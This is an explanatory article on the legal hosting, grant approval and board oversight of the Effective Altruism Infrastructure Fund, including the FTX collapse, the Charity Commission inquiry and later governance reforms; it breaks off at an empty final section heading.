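# The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund: who has hosted and overseen it, from 2017 to 2026

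## What the fund is and who hosted it from 2017 to 2022

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) makes grants to projects that support effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It is one of four funds run by a project called EA Funds, and the other three support work on animal welfare, global health and development, and the long-term future. EAIF has never been a legal entity. It began in 2017 inside a charity that was then called the Centre for Effective Altruism and was renamed Effective Ventures in September 2022. A separate organisation inside that charity was also called the Centre for Effective Altruism, and still is, which makes the fund's history easy to misread.

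### What the fund pays for

EA Funds describes the fund's purpose, on the page *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, as increasing projects' "access to talent, capital, and knowledge". The reasoning is that a grant to an organization that raises money for good charities, or recruits people to work in them, may do more than the same sum given directly to one of those charities. People in the movement call this kind of fundraising and recruiting "meta" work. EA Funds tells donors who want their money to help others as unambiguously as possible that they may prefer to give elsewhere.

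From 2020 to early 2024 the fund made 499 grants worth about $18.9 million. Its yearly totals have been lower since. In *Marginal funding at EAIF*, Harri Besceli (2025) counted 40 grants worth $1.4 million in 2024. For 2025, he had counted 34 grants worth $2.4 million when he wrote and expected the total to reach $2.8 million. EA Funds merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that year. Local and national groups received 26% of the 2024 money, research 18%, and a mixed category of services and infrastructure 29%.

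Grants vary considerably in size. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh, Besceli and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the nine and a half months to March 2024, the managers approved $168,000 for the research group Rethink Priorities to improve a model that compares the cost-effectiveness of different causes. They also approved $9,218 for a three-day conference of 100 people in Sweden, and $7,716 for two animated videos by a YouTube channel with few viewers. They doubted that the videos would be worth the cost, and funded them mainly to find out whether they would be.

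### Fiscal sponsorship

A fund that makes even small grants needs a bank account, staff contracts, accounts that can pass an audit, and a tax status that makes donations deductible. EA Funds gets these through fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity lends its legal status, bank accounts and staff systems to a project that is not a legal entity.

In law, EA Funds is a name for some of the charity's work, not a legal person such as a human being or a company. It needs a host because only a legal person can own property, make a contract or be a party in court. The money that donors give to EAIF therefore belongs to the charity, which must treat it as a restricted fund and spend it only on the purpose for which they gave it. Agreements with grantees bind the charity, and a grantee would have to sue the charity over an unpaid grant.

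EA Funds calls itself "a project of Effective Ventures Foundation" at the foot of its *Help Center* and gives the charity's registration numbers. Effective Ventures described the same arrangement in *EV updates*, when it announced that its sponsored projects would leave and become "independent legal entities".

The board members of a British charity, called trustees, are responsible for it. The *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report on Effective Ventures by the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lists seven principles that courts apply to trustees' decisions. Trustees must stay within their powers, act in good faith and only in the charity's interests, and inform themselves sufficiently. They must weigh every relevant factor, ignore irrelevant ones, manage conflicts of interest, and make a decision that a reasonable board could have made. The last test gives trustees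 wide discretion, since a court does not consider whether it would have made the same decision.

Trustees can delegate daily work to staff but remain responsible for it. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), the board has delegated day-to-day operations to a director of operations and the head of each project, and it put a formal scheme for this delegation in place in early 2023. The head of EA Funds therefore runs the project, but the trustees are legally responsible for it and for every other project in the charity. After the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had funded the charity, the Commission opened an inquiry into the charity and its single board.

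### The two bodies called CEA

In 2011 effective altruists in Oxford had two main organisations. Giving What We Can (GWWC) encourages people to pledge to give away part of their income, and since 2022 it has also run the platform through which people donate to the funds. 80,000 Hours gives career advice. Both wanted to incorporate, and according to the blog post *CEA Disambiguation* (2022) they created the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) as an umbrella organisation to house them. The movement took its name from the centre. CEA became a company only on 23 February 2012, and a registered charity on 20 November that year. It is a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British charities, which has no shareholders. Its trustees are also its company directors, and they elect new trustees.

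Over time, the umbrella charity's staff also began running conferences, supporting local groups, maintaining an online forum and looking after what they called community health. This work amounted to a second organisation, which existed to build the community and which people also called CEA. People who said that CEA ran the EA Global conferences meant the community organisation, while those who said that 80,000 Hours was part of CEA meant the umbrella charity. Using "CEA" only for the community organisation is clearest and fits the present names.

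In September 2022 the umbrella charity renamed itself Effective Ventures (EV) to end the confusion, while CEA kept its name and remained one of several projects within it. The announcement did not make clear exactly what was changing, and that December *CEA Disambiguation* reported that many people still did not know when to use which name.

Effective Ventures was a pair of charities. EV UK is the Oxford company, and EV US, formerly Centre for Effective Altruism USA Inc., is a separate American charity with 501(c)(3) status, which lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income. Having a charity in each country allowed EA Funds to offer tax relief to British and American donors from its launch. The two charities also sponsored a number of projects jointly. They were legally distinct but not independent of each other, because EV UK was the sole member of EV US until December 2022. A sole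 member is similar to a company's only shareholder and normally has the power to choose the board.

### From Community Building to Infrastructure

CEA developed EA Funds while its staff were at Y Combinator, a Californian programme that coaches young start-ups and some nonprofits. CEA announced in *Fundraising for 2017* that the programme had accepted it on 14 December 2016. On 8 February 2017, CEA proposed the funds to the effective altruism movement in *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) and asked for comments, adding that its mentors at Y Combinator were excited about the idea. A trial version opened at the end of the month. CEA wrote in *CEA strategic update, March 2017* (2017) that it had used the programme's expertise that quarter to move money through the new funds.

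According to EA Funds, the idea had two models. One was a donor lottery that Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano had run, in which donors pool their money and a draw picks one of them to direct all of it. The other was Nick Beckstead's donor-advised fund, the EA Giving Group. Donors to such a fund give their money to a charity and keep only the right to advise on its use.

EA Funds based its legal design on the donor-advised fund. Kerry Vaughan (2017) explained in *EA Funds beta launch* that donors transferred ownership of their gifts to the umbrella charity, each fund's managers recommended grants, and the trustees had to approve them. Vaughan listed this among the reasons not to donate, because donors had to trust the host. If a manager resigned with money still in the fund, or recommended a grant outside the fund's description, the charity would have to use its own discretion.

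The launch was a three-month test with four funds: Animal Welfare, Far Future, Global Health and Development, and Effective Altruism Community Building, which became EAIF. In one passage of the same post, Vaughan called the community building fund the "Movement Building fund". Beckstead managed it alone and also managed Far Future. He was then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the largest funder of the umbrella charity and its projects. He was also a trustee of the umbrella charity, so he sat on the board that approved the grants he recommended. Vaughan disclosed the trusteeship, and also that CEA, the fund's host, had received large sums from the EA Giving Group and might receive money from the new fund.

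All four funds had managers from Open Philanthropy. Vaughan defended this by saying that nobody knew how much money would come in, and that the managers already studied the relevant fields for their jobs, so they could spend even a small pool well without much extra work. If the funds continued after the trial, Vaughan wanted at most half of the managers to come from Open Philanthropy.

By 2020 the fund was called the Effective Altruism Meta Fund, and a committee ran it. Luke Ding was chair, Alex Foster, Denise Melchin, Matt Wage and Peter McIntyre were members, and Beckstead had become an adviser. That August the committee had to rename the fund because of a trademark infringement claim. It chose Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund after consulting other grantmakers and CEA's staff. Jonas Vollmer, the new head of EA Funds, announced the change in *The EA Meta Fund is now the EA Infrastructure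 Fund*. The fund's scope did not change.

### The separation from CEA's management in 2020

Until 2020, EA Funds was a CEA programme like the conferences or the forum, and CEA's executive director supervised it. Max Dalton (2020), who held that post, proposed changing this in *CEA's plans for 2020*. He argued in April that EA Funds and GWWC dealt with charitable donations, while the rest of CEA dealt with community engagement. He thought the two projects could achieve more with more focus and staff time, and that CEA could concentrate on a narrower range of work. He planned to find a leader for GWWC first and then turn to EA Funds.

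Vollmer joined in mid-2020 (in June according to his own announcement, in July according to a later one). In August he expected EA Funds to leave CEA's core management within six to twelve months, but it took about four. In December he passed his probation and began reporting to the board, which GWWC's new head had been doing since October. Dalton and Vollmer (2020) announced the separation in *Giving What We Can & EA Funds now operate independently of CEA*.

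The change was smaller than that title suggests. Before December, Vollmer answered to Dalton, who answered to the board; afterwards, Vollmer answered to the same board directly. EA Funds stayed in the same legal entity, and CEA's operations team went on supporting it. 80,000 Hours already had this arrangement. EA Funds planned to raise money for its own costs independently of CEA the organisation from 2021, though the donations would still arrive through CEA the legal entity. EA Funds no longer answered to another project's manager, but it was no more independent of the trustees, who could still refuse a grant and would also have had to settle any dispute between EA Funds and CEA.

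In April, Dalton had explained the separation mostly in terms of focus and opportunity. In December, Dalton and Vollmer also presented it as a step towards correcting two of CEA's earlier mistakes: it had taken on too many unrelated projects with no clear common purpose, and it had put too little into GWWC. Only the first concerns EA Funds. They also listed donors' complaints from 2019 about the funds: grants had not matched what donors expected, especially in the Long-Term Future Fund; the funds had handled conflicts of interest badly; and donors heard too little about where their money went. During 2020, EA Funds rewrote its descriptions of the funds, clarified its conflict-of-interest policy and began sending regular payout reports.

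Donors seemed happier by the end of that year. They rated their likelihood of recommending EA Funds to a friend or colleague at an average of 8.5 on a scale of one to ten, up from 7.1 at the beginning of the year. But the later survey specified a friend "with interests similar to your own", which probably raised the score. EAIF received the lowest rating of the four funds for grant quality, at 7.3. Vollmer still reported to Dalton throughout this period, so the improvement supports the decision to hire a full-time head but is weak evidence on whether EA Funds needed to leave CEA's management.

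EA Funds was too small to operate without a host. In 2020, it had two full-time staff, cost $190,000 to run, and made $6.9 million in grants.

EAIF then grew while donations to it fell. The *EA Infrastructure Fund November 2021 grant recommendations* (2021) puts the fund's grants for 2021 at more than $5 million. Donations from January to November were $1.4 million, down from $1.7 million in the same months of 2020. The fund's managers expected a gap of over $3 million a year that perhaps only large donors such as Open Philanthropy could fill, and they had started applying to such donors for grants.

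The operations team also left CEA at the end of 2021 to become a separate project within the umbrella charity, and in September 2022 it took the name EV Ops. From then on, EA Funds no longer relied on CEA for its administration, but it still relied on the umbrella charity.

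## How donations reach the fund and how grants are approved

Fund managers recommend the EAIF's grants, and the host charity checks each recommendation and makes the payment. CEA took over this role from the umbrella charity in 2025 and follows much the same procedure.

### The path of a donation

Suppose a British donor gave £100 to the fund in 2019, when EA Funds still ran its own donation platform. The donor chose the fund on the website and paid the umbrella charity, which could refuse the gift. Once the charity accepted it, the donor could no longer take it back or decide which project received it. The £100 became part of the fund's restricted balance, so the trustees could not spend it on the charity's other projects or move it to the Animal Welfare Fund.

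Larger donors sometimes arranged their gifts outside the platform, according to *Effective Altruism Funds Project Updates* by Sam Deere (2019), who then led EA Funds. These gifts counted towards a fund's balance but not towards the platform's donation total. Deere thought this was why the EAIF, then called the Meta Fund, seemed to have paid out more than $2 million after receiving less than $1.7 million.

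The managers decide which applications to recommend. They compare projects partly by expected value, which is the value of a result multiplied by its probability. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* gives the example of a 1% chance of $100,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both are worth $1,000 on average, so a project that will probably fail can still deserve a grant. The managers also consider whether someone else would fund the project anyway, and whether they would learn something from it even if it failed.

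One manager leads on each application and puts a grant to the vote, and the other managers have five days to respond. The fund recommends the grant if the average vote is above a threshold. By default the lead's vote counts double, so a 4 from the lead and a 1 from one colleague would average 3, not 2.5. Usually only about two managers vote, and the result usually matches the lead's recommendation, so one person's judgement settles most applications. In November 2025 the fund had only two managers, Besceli and Jamie Harris.

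The host reviews only the applications that the managers recommend. In 2019, according to Deere, the umbrella charity's staff checked that each recommended grant fell within the fund's scope, looked for any large risk of harm, and made sure that the grant was legal, which for a charity includes serving a charitable purpose. The trustees then had to approve the grant before anyone could pay the grantee.

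This review took much less work than the managers' own evaluation. Deere put the charity's staff costs at roughly $750 a grant, based on about $90,000 a year and 120 grants. A typical team of four managers, who were then volunteers, spent time he valued at $2,000 to $4,000 on each recommendation. The host checked for grants that it could not lawfully or safely make, and left the managers to judge which projects were best.

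The *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* quoted a claim that CEA had needed to "step in" and help evaluate the EAIF's grants. A member of EA Funds' staff replied that this was false or at least misleading. According to the reply, the funds do most of the evaluation themselves, but EA Funds asks CEA's community health team, which handles interpersonal problems in the movement, to review issues of that kind.

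Payment comes last and can take a while because the host must first collect bank details and other information from the grantee. The host also decides when to pay. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025) announced that Effective Ventures and CEA would not process new grant recommendations in June and July 2025, while the projects moved. The managers kept evaluating applications, but successful applicants had to wait until August to be paid.

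### When the host and the managers disagree

The EA Funds *Frequently Asked Questions* includes the question "What if EVF [the Effective Ventures Foundation] and Fund managers disagree?" The answer depends mostly on who owns the money. The host can refuse a recommended grant, and the managers cannot force it to pay or move the fund's money to another charity. But the host cannot spend the money from a refused grant however it likes, because the restriction on the money still applies. Unless the managers change the proposal, the grant will probably not be made and the money will stay in the fund for a later one.

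The host has the stronger position in a longer dispute. Each fund's chair recommends new managers, but in 2019 the umbrella charity appointed them. It could presumably have replaced a team it could not work with, while the managers' last resort was to resign.

### The donation platform moves to GWWC

EA Funds' platform also took donations for individual charities, ran the donor lottery, and hosted the dashboard where GWWC members recorded their giving. In late 2021 the two projects began to divide this work so that EA Funds could focus on grants and GWWC on donors. GWWC opened a portal under its own name in April 2022. On 23 May, Giving What We Can (2022) announced the change in *EA Funds donation platform is moving to Giving What We Can*.

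GWWC took over the donation pages, donor accounts and payment processing, along with the lottery and a site for cryptocurrency gifts. EA Funds kept the applications, the grantmaking and its own website, which it planned to aim more at applicants. GWWC's website had almost ten times the traffic of EA Funds' and was already the platform's largest source of new donors. One user thought it odd that visitors to the funds' website would have to give through another organisation's. GWWC replied that they could still start from the funds' website, which would at least link to the donation portal.

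The transfer changed who managed the platform but not who owned the money. GWWC and EA Funds were both projects of the umbrella charity, so a donor who used the new portal still gave to that charity. In a comment on *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* (2022), a forum post that criticised the charity, GWWC's head said that the charity's finance staff reconciled GWWC's donations, sold donated shares, and passed the money on to other organisations.

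According to the same comment, GWWC did not leave at once because it would have had to set up new charities in Britain and the United States, restart every recurring donation, and deal with people who had named the old charity in their wills. GWWC's head estimated that many ways of doing this would set the project back by one or two years. GWWC announced its departure a year later and completed it on 31 August 2024, with its own charities in both countries and an organization in Canada awaiting charitable status.

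Since then the platform and the fund have had different legal owners. A donation made to the EAIF through the platform today goes first to one of GWWC's charities, whose board is responsible for the money until the charity passes it on to the fund's host. The host is now CEA, whose staff do the legal and due diligence review that Effective Ventures' staff used to do. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* promises that each fund's money, including the balances that Effective Ventures hands over, will stay restricted to that fund's grants.

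Donors can give to the EAIF through GWWC's platform, but GWWC no longer recommends it. GWWC now recommends only funds whose managers it has assessed in the relevant field. It has assessed EA Funds' grantmaking on animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, and recommends the Animal Welfare Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. It has not yet assessed the kind of grants the EAIF makes, so the lack of a recommendation is not evidence that those grants are poor.

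### A year in the accounts

The effect of these arrangements is visible in Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*. The year began two months before GWWC left and ended the day before EA Funds was due to merge with CEA. EV UK, the British charity, kept separate restricted balances for the money that EA Funds and GWWC granted to others:

| | EA Funds grantmaking | GWWC grantmaking |
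|---|---|---|
| Balance on 1 July 2024 | £4,873,609 | £6,282,264 |
| Income | £1,668,659 | £815,846 |
| Spending | £2,579,974 | £7,033,429 |
| Balance on 30 June 2025 | £3,962,294 | £64,681 |

These figures combine all four of EA Funds' funds, so they do not show the EAIF's share. They also leave out EV US, the American charity, which published its own accounts.

EA Funds' balance fell by £911,315 because it spent more than it received. Its income had been £4,271,251 the year before. GWWC's departure may explain part of the drop in income, since people who used the platform no longer gave directly to EV UK. The income figure may also understate donations, because Effective Ventures deducts some charges for its central services from a project's recorded income.

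GWWC's balance fell almost to zero during the year, probably mostly because EV UK granted £4,908,020 to Giving What We Can UK, the new British charity. Donors had given this money to EV UK through GWWC's platform, for GWWC to pass on to the charities it supported. When GWWC became a separate legal entity, EV UK had to grant it the money before GWWC could control it.

Effective Ventures also kept a separate balance for EA Funds' running costs, and this balance ended the year £141,442 in deficit. The charity did not use the nearly £4 million it then held for EA Funds' grants to cover the deficit. CEA was to cover it the following year.

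### Grants to the host's own projects

The EAIF supports organisations that build up effective altruism, and several of the largest were projects of the umbrella charity. According to EA Funds' *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*, the fund has given CEA money for its general costs and for Community Building Grants, which pay people who organise local and national groups. It has also funded 80,000 Hours and the Forethought Foundation, which supported research on global priorities. All three belonged to the umbrella charity, which had to approve the grants.

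When the fund and the recipient were in the same legal entity, such a grant moved money from one of the charity's restricted balances to another. In the year to June 2025, for example, EV UK transferred £17,824 from one of its projects, Non-Trivial, to another, CEA, to help pay for a conference. A charity cannot make a contract with itself, so neither project could have sued the other over the terms of such a transfer.

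EA Funds had rules to limit favouritism. The charity's projects had to apply like everybody else, and a manager with close ties to an applicant could not argue for the grant. EA Funds told donors in *Does any money go to the Centre for Effective Altruism* that nobody encouraged or obliged the managers to fund CEA, and that neither CEA nor the managers took a fee from donations.

These rules applied to the managers and could not remove the conflict on the board. A single trustee can step aside, as Patrick Gruban did. Gruban, a trustee of EV UK and former co-director of Effective Altruism Germany, took no part in decisions on the roughly £425,000 that the charity granted to that group in the year to June 2025. But every trustee was responsible for 80,000 Hours while it belonged to the charity, so any trustee who approved a grant to it was also responsible for it. The trustees also owed their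 legal duty to the charity, and funding one of its projects could well be in its interests. Donors who wanted to fund the best project regardless of who hosted it, and outside applicants competing for the same money, had the most reason to worry.

*Bad Omens in current EA Governance*, signed by Ludwig, made the broader case against the arrangement in December 2022, arguing that one board controlled organisations that appeared independent and that this misled donors. Under the name of GWWC, the charity recommended funds that it ran. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, had paid $177,000 in July 2021 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, another of the charity's projects. Ludwig wanted to break the charity up, starting with the projects that gave or received grants.

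Ludwig corrected several claims. The post first said that the charity took this form so that its board could control the whole movement's strategy. After reading the replies, Ludwig accepted that the purpose was to share administration and oversight. Ludwig had also missed a page where GWWC disclosed its conflicts of interest. Ludwig still thought the projects had too little protection from interference by the board or from each other's legal problems, and the corrections do not affect that argument.

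GWWC's head replied that the trustees had never influenced its strategy in two and a half years, and that a fairer complaint would be that a few busy people had too little time for so many projects. Another commenter pointed out that the boards had delegated most decisions to project heads, and that many of the EAIF's grants went to work outside the charity. These replies are evidence that the trustees seldom interfered, but they do not address Ludwig's point that the trustees could. An overstretched board is also less likely to notice a bad grant.

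Peter Wildeford, whose organisation Rethink Priorities sponsors projects in a similar way, defended the structure. He argued that a project cannot use a charity's tax status without legally becoming part of it, and that sponsorship had saved one new research group hundreds of hours of work. Another commenter replied that American charities can buy in accounting and payroll services, and that a large project might save money by leaving its sponsor. Both can be right, since small projects benefit most from sharing services. EA Funds was a small employer but a large grantmaker, distributing millions of pounds a year.

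One commenter was comfortable with most of the arrangement but not with EA Funds' place in it. The charity already had a lot of influence over which projects received money, and through EA Funds it also legally controlled ordinary donors' donations. A separate board could at least have monitored the managers. Another commenter wanted EA Funds to promise never to make undisclosed grants to the charity's own projects. EA Funds sometimes withheld grantees' names, and outsiders could not check those grants for favouritism.

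Someone in the thread also asked what would happen to the money in EA Funds if the host went bankrupt. Although the trustees could not spend a restricted donation on another project, anyone with a claim arising from another project could still sue the charity that held it.

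## What the FTX collapse showed about the board's oversight

FTX and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. According to Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024), a court later sentenced FTX's co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for defrauding customers and investors. Both Effective Ventures charities had received FTX money in 2022, and two of EV UK's trustees held roles in FTX's philanthropy. The charity that held the EAIF's donations faced a possible claim from the FTX estate, which was collecting money to repay creditors.

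### Oversight before November 2022

By then Effective Ventures sponsored about a dozen projects, including EA Funds, a quarterly journal and a conference venue near Oxford. In *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* (2023), the trustees Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rebecca Kagan wrote that neither of its two charities had previously had a chief executive, and that the project heads reported directly to the boards.

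The trustees were volunteers. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of EV US in January 2023, later wrote that they gave the charities more time than most non-profit trustees do, but that each project got less of it because there were so many projects. The charities had built their systems for a smaller organisation and had not kept them up to date. EV UK's only in-house lawyer started in July 2022 and covered every project that operated in Britain. EV US had no full-time in-house lawyer. The boards had no policy for what to do if one project took risks that endangered the others.

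Financial oversight was particularly weak. In 2022 some projects spent grants that the FTX Foundation, the exchange's philanthropic arm, had promised but not yet paid, so they were in effect spending the charity's unrestricted money, which nobody had allocated to them. Robinson called this a clear mistake. The charity could not lawfully have covered such a shortfall from the EAIF's restricted balance, but the fund relied on the same finance and legal staff as the charity's other projects, and a host without reserves might not have been able to pay them.

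Robinson arrived after these events and had led the clean-up, so might have been inclined to stress how bad things had been. But the regulator's findings on the charity's finances support Robinson's account.

### Why a claim on one project threatened all of them

If FTX had given money to Longview, a sponsored project that advises large donors, the gift would have belonged to the charity, and FTX's estate would have had to recover it from the charity. If the charity owed more than it could pay, all its projects would have been part of an insolvent organisation, even those that had never dealt with FTX. In *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*, the trustees gave this shared legal structure as their reason for coordinating the projects' legal, financial and communications strategies much more closely than before.

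It was less clear whether creditors could have reached the EAIF's own balance. A commenter on the forum post *CEA serious incident report* (2022) explained that donors in many jurisdictions can restrict a gift so that general creditors cannot take it. A charity can intend to provide this protection but fail to do so. The commenter estimated that the charities had received more than $30 million from the FTX Future Fund, the foundation's grantmaking programme, and had total assets of about $44 million, based on the latest public figures, which were rather old. The commenter had suggested that a legally safer organisation hold new donations meant for EA Funds.

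GWWC tried to reassure donors in *Update on GWWC donation platform*, a statement signed by Luke. GWWC wrote that both charities were solvent and would remain so even without the money from FTX, and that it planned to go on accepting donations and passing them on. The statement did not cover whether the restrictions on donations would protect them from creditors.

Applicants to the EAIF noticed the strain. The forum post *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking* passed on reports that the fund had stopped considering applications and withheld payments on grants it had already approved. Caleb Parikh, who by then ran EA Funds, replied that the fund was still considering applications and paying out grants, but more slowly than usual, particularly for large grants.

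No published source shows that FTX money went into the EAIF. The best evidence is a commenter's summary of court papers on EV US, in a thread started by Oliver Habryka, who has been a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. According to the summary, most of the FTX money went to CEA and Longview, while the Atlas Fellowship received $2.5 million and the Long-Term Future Fund and GWWC received about $750,000 each. The summary does not mention the EAIF, but it covers only EV US, so the EAIF could have received a smaller sum through EV UK. As far as anyone has shown, the EAIF was at risk because of its host, not its own donors.

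### The settlements

Both charities settled with the estate. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that FTX asked a Delaware judge on 14 November 2023 to approve the agreement with EV US. In December, Effective Ventures announced that the two charities had paid a total of $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

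The Charity Commission later reported a payment of only $4,246,503 because it regulates EV UK but not EV US, and had counted only EV UK's payment. EV US had paid the other $22.54 million. Habryka noticed the apparent contradiction and guessed this explanation, which a reply confirmed.

EV US had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate agreed not to pursue. A commenter in the same thread thought the charity would have had a better defence for the 2018 payments, because FTX's sister company, Alameda, was less clearly insolvent then and the payments were more than four years old when FTX went bankrupt.

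Donors to the EAIF did not pay for any of this. Effective Ventures used money from FTX or money that another donor had agreed to put towards the settlement. It promised not to use any other money already given to a particular project. Its announcement did not name the other donor, but Habryka guessed that it was Open Philanthropy.

The forum post *FTX examiner report* quotes a court-appointed examiner's finding that the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. If that total includes Effective Ventures, as seems likely, the two charities paid more than a third of it.

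### The Charity Commission's inquiry

EV UK reported the bankruptcy to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, and the Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December. It used its legal powers to demand documents from the trustees and third parties, and published its findings on 22 May 2024.

The Charity Commission said the trustees had "acted diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They ringfenced the £3.3 million and $300,000 that EV UK still held from FTX and its affiliates. They also obtained a defence against money laundering from the National Crime Agency, which protects people from committing an offence when they deal with money they suspect is criminal. The Commission found no evidence that conflicts of interest over FTX's grants had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

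Its findings on the years before the collapse were much less favourable. The charity's governing document had rules on conflicts of interest, but the charity gave trustees and staff no formal training or guidance on recognising or reporting them. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022. The charity also did not follow its financial policies or regularly review them as its income grew, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

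The two trustees with links to FTX were Nick Beckstead and Will MacAskill. Beckstead, who had been the EAIF's first manager, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and sat on the boards of both EV UK and EV US. MacAskill had been a trustee of EV UK since its founding and was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. He wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that he gave up the advisory role after the collapse. The Charity Commission (2024) said in its press release that it was not always clear whether the two were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation.

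This qualifies the finding that there were no unmanaged conflicts, because a charity that does not ask its trustees to declare their interests will have fewer records for an inquiry to examine. The Commission did get evidence from outside the charity, and it said the missing process had exposed the charity to risk even though no problems arose in practice. Its conclusion is good evidence that nobody misused their position, but it does not show that the board would have caught somebody who did.

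Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report, saying it found "no wrongdoing". It quoted the Commission's conclusion that the trustees "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity", but left out the start of the sentence, which referred to weaknesses in the charity and its governance. It did say it had since expanded its finance and legal teams and strengthened its ways of preventing conflicts.

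The inquiry covered only EV UK, which had received about a sixth of the FTX money that the two charities returned. No comparable public report exists on the board of EV US.

### The reforms

The trustees without links to FTX excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about the bankruptcy. This dealt with the conflict of interest but meant the two could take little part in the boards' main work. Beckstead left both boards on 23 August 2023. The trustees Eli Rose and Lincoln Quirk explained in *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (2023) that he could no longer contribute enough to justify staying. MacAskill left a month later. He had planned to wait until the board found new trustees, according to *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK* (2023), but recruitment took longer than expected.

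By October 2024, when Robinson published an account of the reforms, every trustee from before the collapse had left. The main changes and the problems they addressed were:

| Reform | Problem |
|---|---|
| A chief executive for EV UK (November 2022) and EV US (January 2023) | Urgent decisions needed agreement among seven trustees on two boards |
| A formal scheme of delegation at EV UK (early 2023) | Trustees and project heads needed a clear division of powers |
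| New trustees on both boards, with more weight on operational experience | Some trustees were burnt out or could not vote on FTX matters, and earlier selection had favoured fields like philosophy |
| Background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000 | It was unclear how much effort the charities had put into researching donors |
| Conflict declarations on joining and at every vote, with annual reminders | A policy existed, but trustees seldom discussed it |
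| Minimum reserves and clearer rules on spending | Projects had spent money they did not have |
| A written agreement between EV UK and EV US | Regulators could have been confused about how independent the two charities were |

Robinson wrote that the charities made these changes on their own initiative rather than on the Commission's recommendation. The boards had discussed reform before the collapse but done little about it.

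The donor checks are the reform most directly connected to FTX, but Robinson doubted that they would have exposed the fraud. The charities' screening tool mostly searches existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and FTX's fraud was not yet known. Detecting it would have required at least an expert audit of the company's finances. The reserve rules would have been more useful, since they limit the damage when a large donor fails, whether or not that donor is honest.

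Some of the reforms created new problems. Robinson became chief executive of CEA while still running EV US, and admitted that ideally different people would have done the two jobs. A long search had not found a suitable replacement. The boards were also small, with four trustees in the United States and three in Britain in October 2024, so a single absence or conflict of interest could make it hard to reach a decision.

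### The Mintz investigation and calls for another

Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known about the fraud. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

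The finding is reassuring, but it covers only whether trustees knew of criminal activity. Trustees can be unaware of a crime and still be careless about a donor, and Effective Ventures acknowledged that such knowledge was not the only concern. It withheld the details to avoid waiving legal privilege or exposing people who had spoken in confidence. Outsiders therefore have to trust a summary from the organisation under investigation and a short statement from the firm it hired.

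In July 2024 a forum post called for an independent investigation of how the movement's leaders had dealt with FTX and Bankman-Fried. Some supporters of an investigation hoped to restore trust by finding out who had been at fault, while others mainly wanted to learn which practices had let the damage spread and how to change them. The charities' silence had added to the demand. For months after the collapse they had required staff and trustees to get approval before speaking publicly about FTX, a policy Robinson thought had seriously hindered the community's attempts to understand what had happened.

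Robinson nevertheless opposed another inquiry. Journalists and courts had already uncovered a great deal, so an investigator would need private information to find anything new. People with such information would probably insist on confidentiality, and a report that concealed their evidence would not restore trust. Sceptics would not believe an investigator from inside the movement, and an outsider might misunderstand the movement.

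This is a strong argument against investigating who knew what about Bankman-Fried, but a weaker one against examining how the boards worked, since much of that evidence is in the charities' own minutes, policies and accounts. The Charity Commission answered several such questions about EV UK without publishing anyone's private testimony. A similar review of EV US would have been possible, although it would still have cost money and might have raised the same problems of legal privilege.

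### The overlap with Open Philanthropy

Like Beckstead and MacAskill, Claire Zabel was a trustee with ties to a funder. She sat on EV UK's board while working as a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, where she led the team that funded the growth of the effective altruism community. Max Daniel, the EAIF's chair since mid-2021, joined that team in November 2022, and Zabel supervised him there. She also met regularly with Parikh to advise him on running EA Funds, as Parikh (2023) disclosed in *EA Funds organisational update*.

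Zabel therefore had influence at several stages of the fund's work. Her employer had also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year and provided a substantial part of the money that the EAIF and the Long-Term Future Fund gave away. In a comment on *EA Funds organisational update*, Parikh put the operating costs of all four funds at about $700,000 a year.

Parikh pointed out that Open Philanthropy attached few conditions to its grants and, as an organisation, saw little of what the funds did. But on several occasions he had met fund managers who wanted to give its views more weight than he or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. This suggests that depending on its money influenced them even without instructions.

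The end of the FTX Future Fund made this more concerning, because it left projects with fewer large funders to apply to. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff proposed a separation from EA Funds. Daniel was to step down as chair on 2 August, and Parikh would meet a trustee who did not work for Open Philanthropy. EA Funds also became unlikely to let Open Philanthropy employees chair a fund, though they could still be ordinary fund managers.

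Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants to the two funds with a temporary match. For six months it would add $2 to every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund. Zabel said the match was meant to amplify the judgement of donors outside Open Philanthropy, and that nobody should take it as a strong endorsement of the funds.

Parikh expected the EAIF to receive about $67,000 a month from donors, which the match would raise to about $200,000. He estimated that the fund could usefully spend $800,000 a month, which left a gap of $600,000. Another $200,000 a month in donations would have closed the gap, since the match would have tripled them.

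### How the match ended

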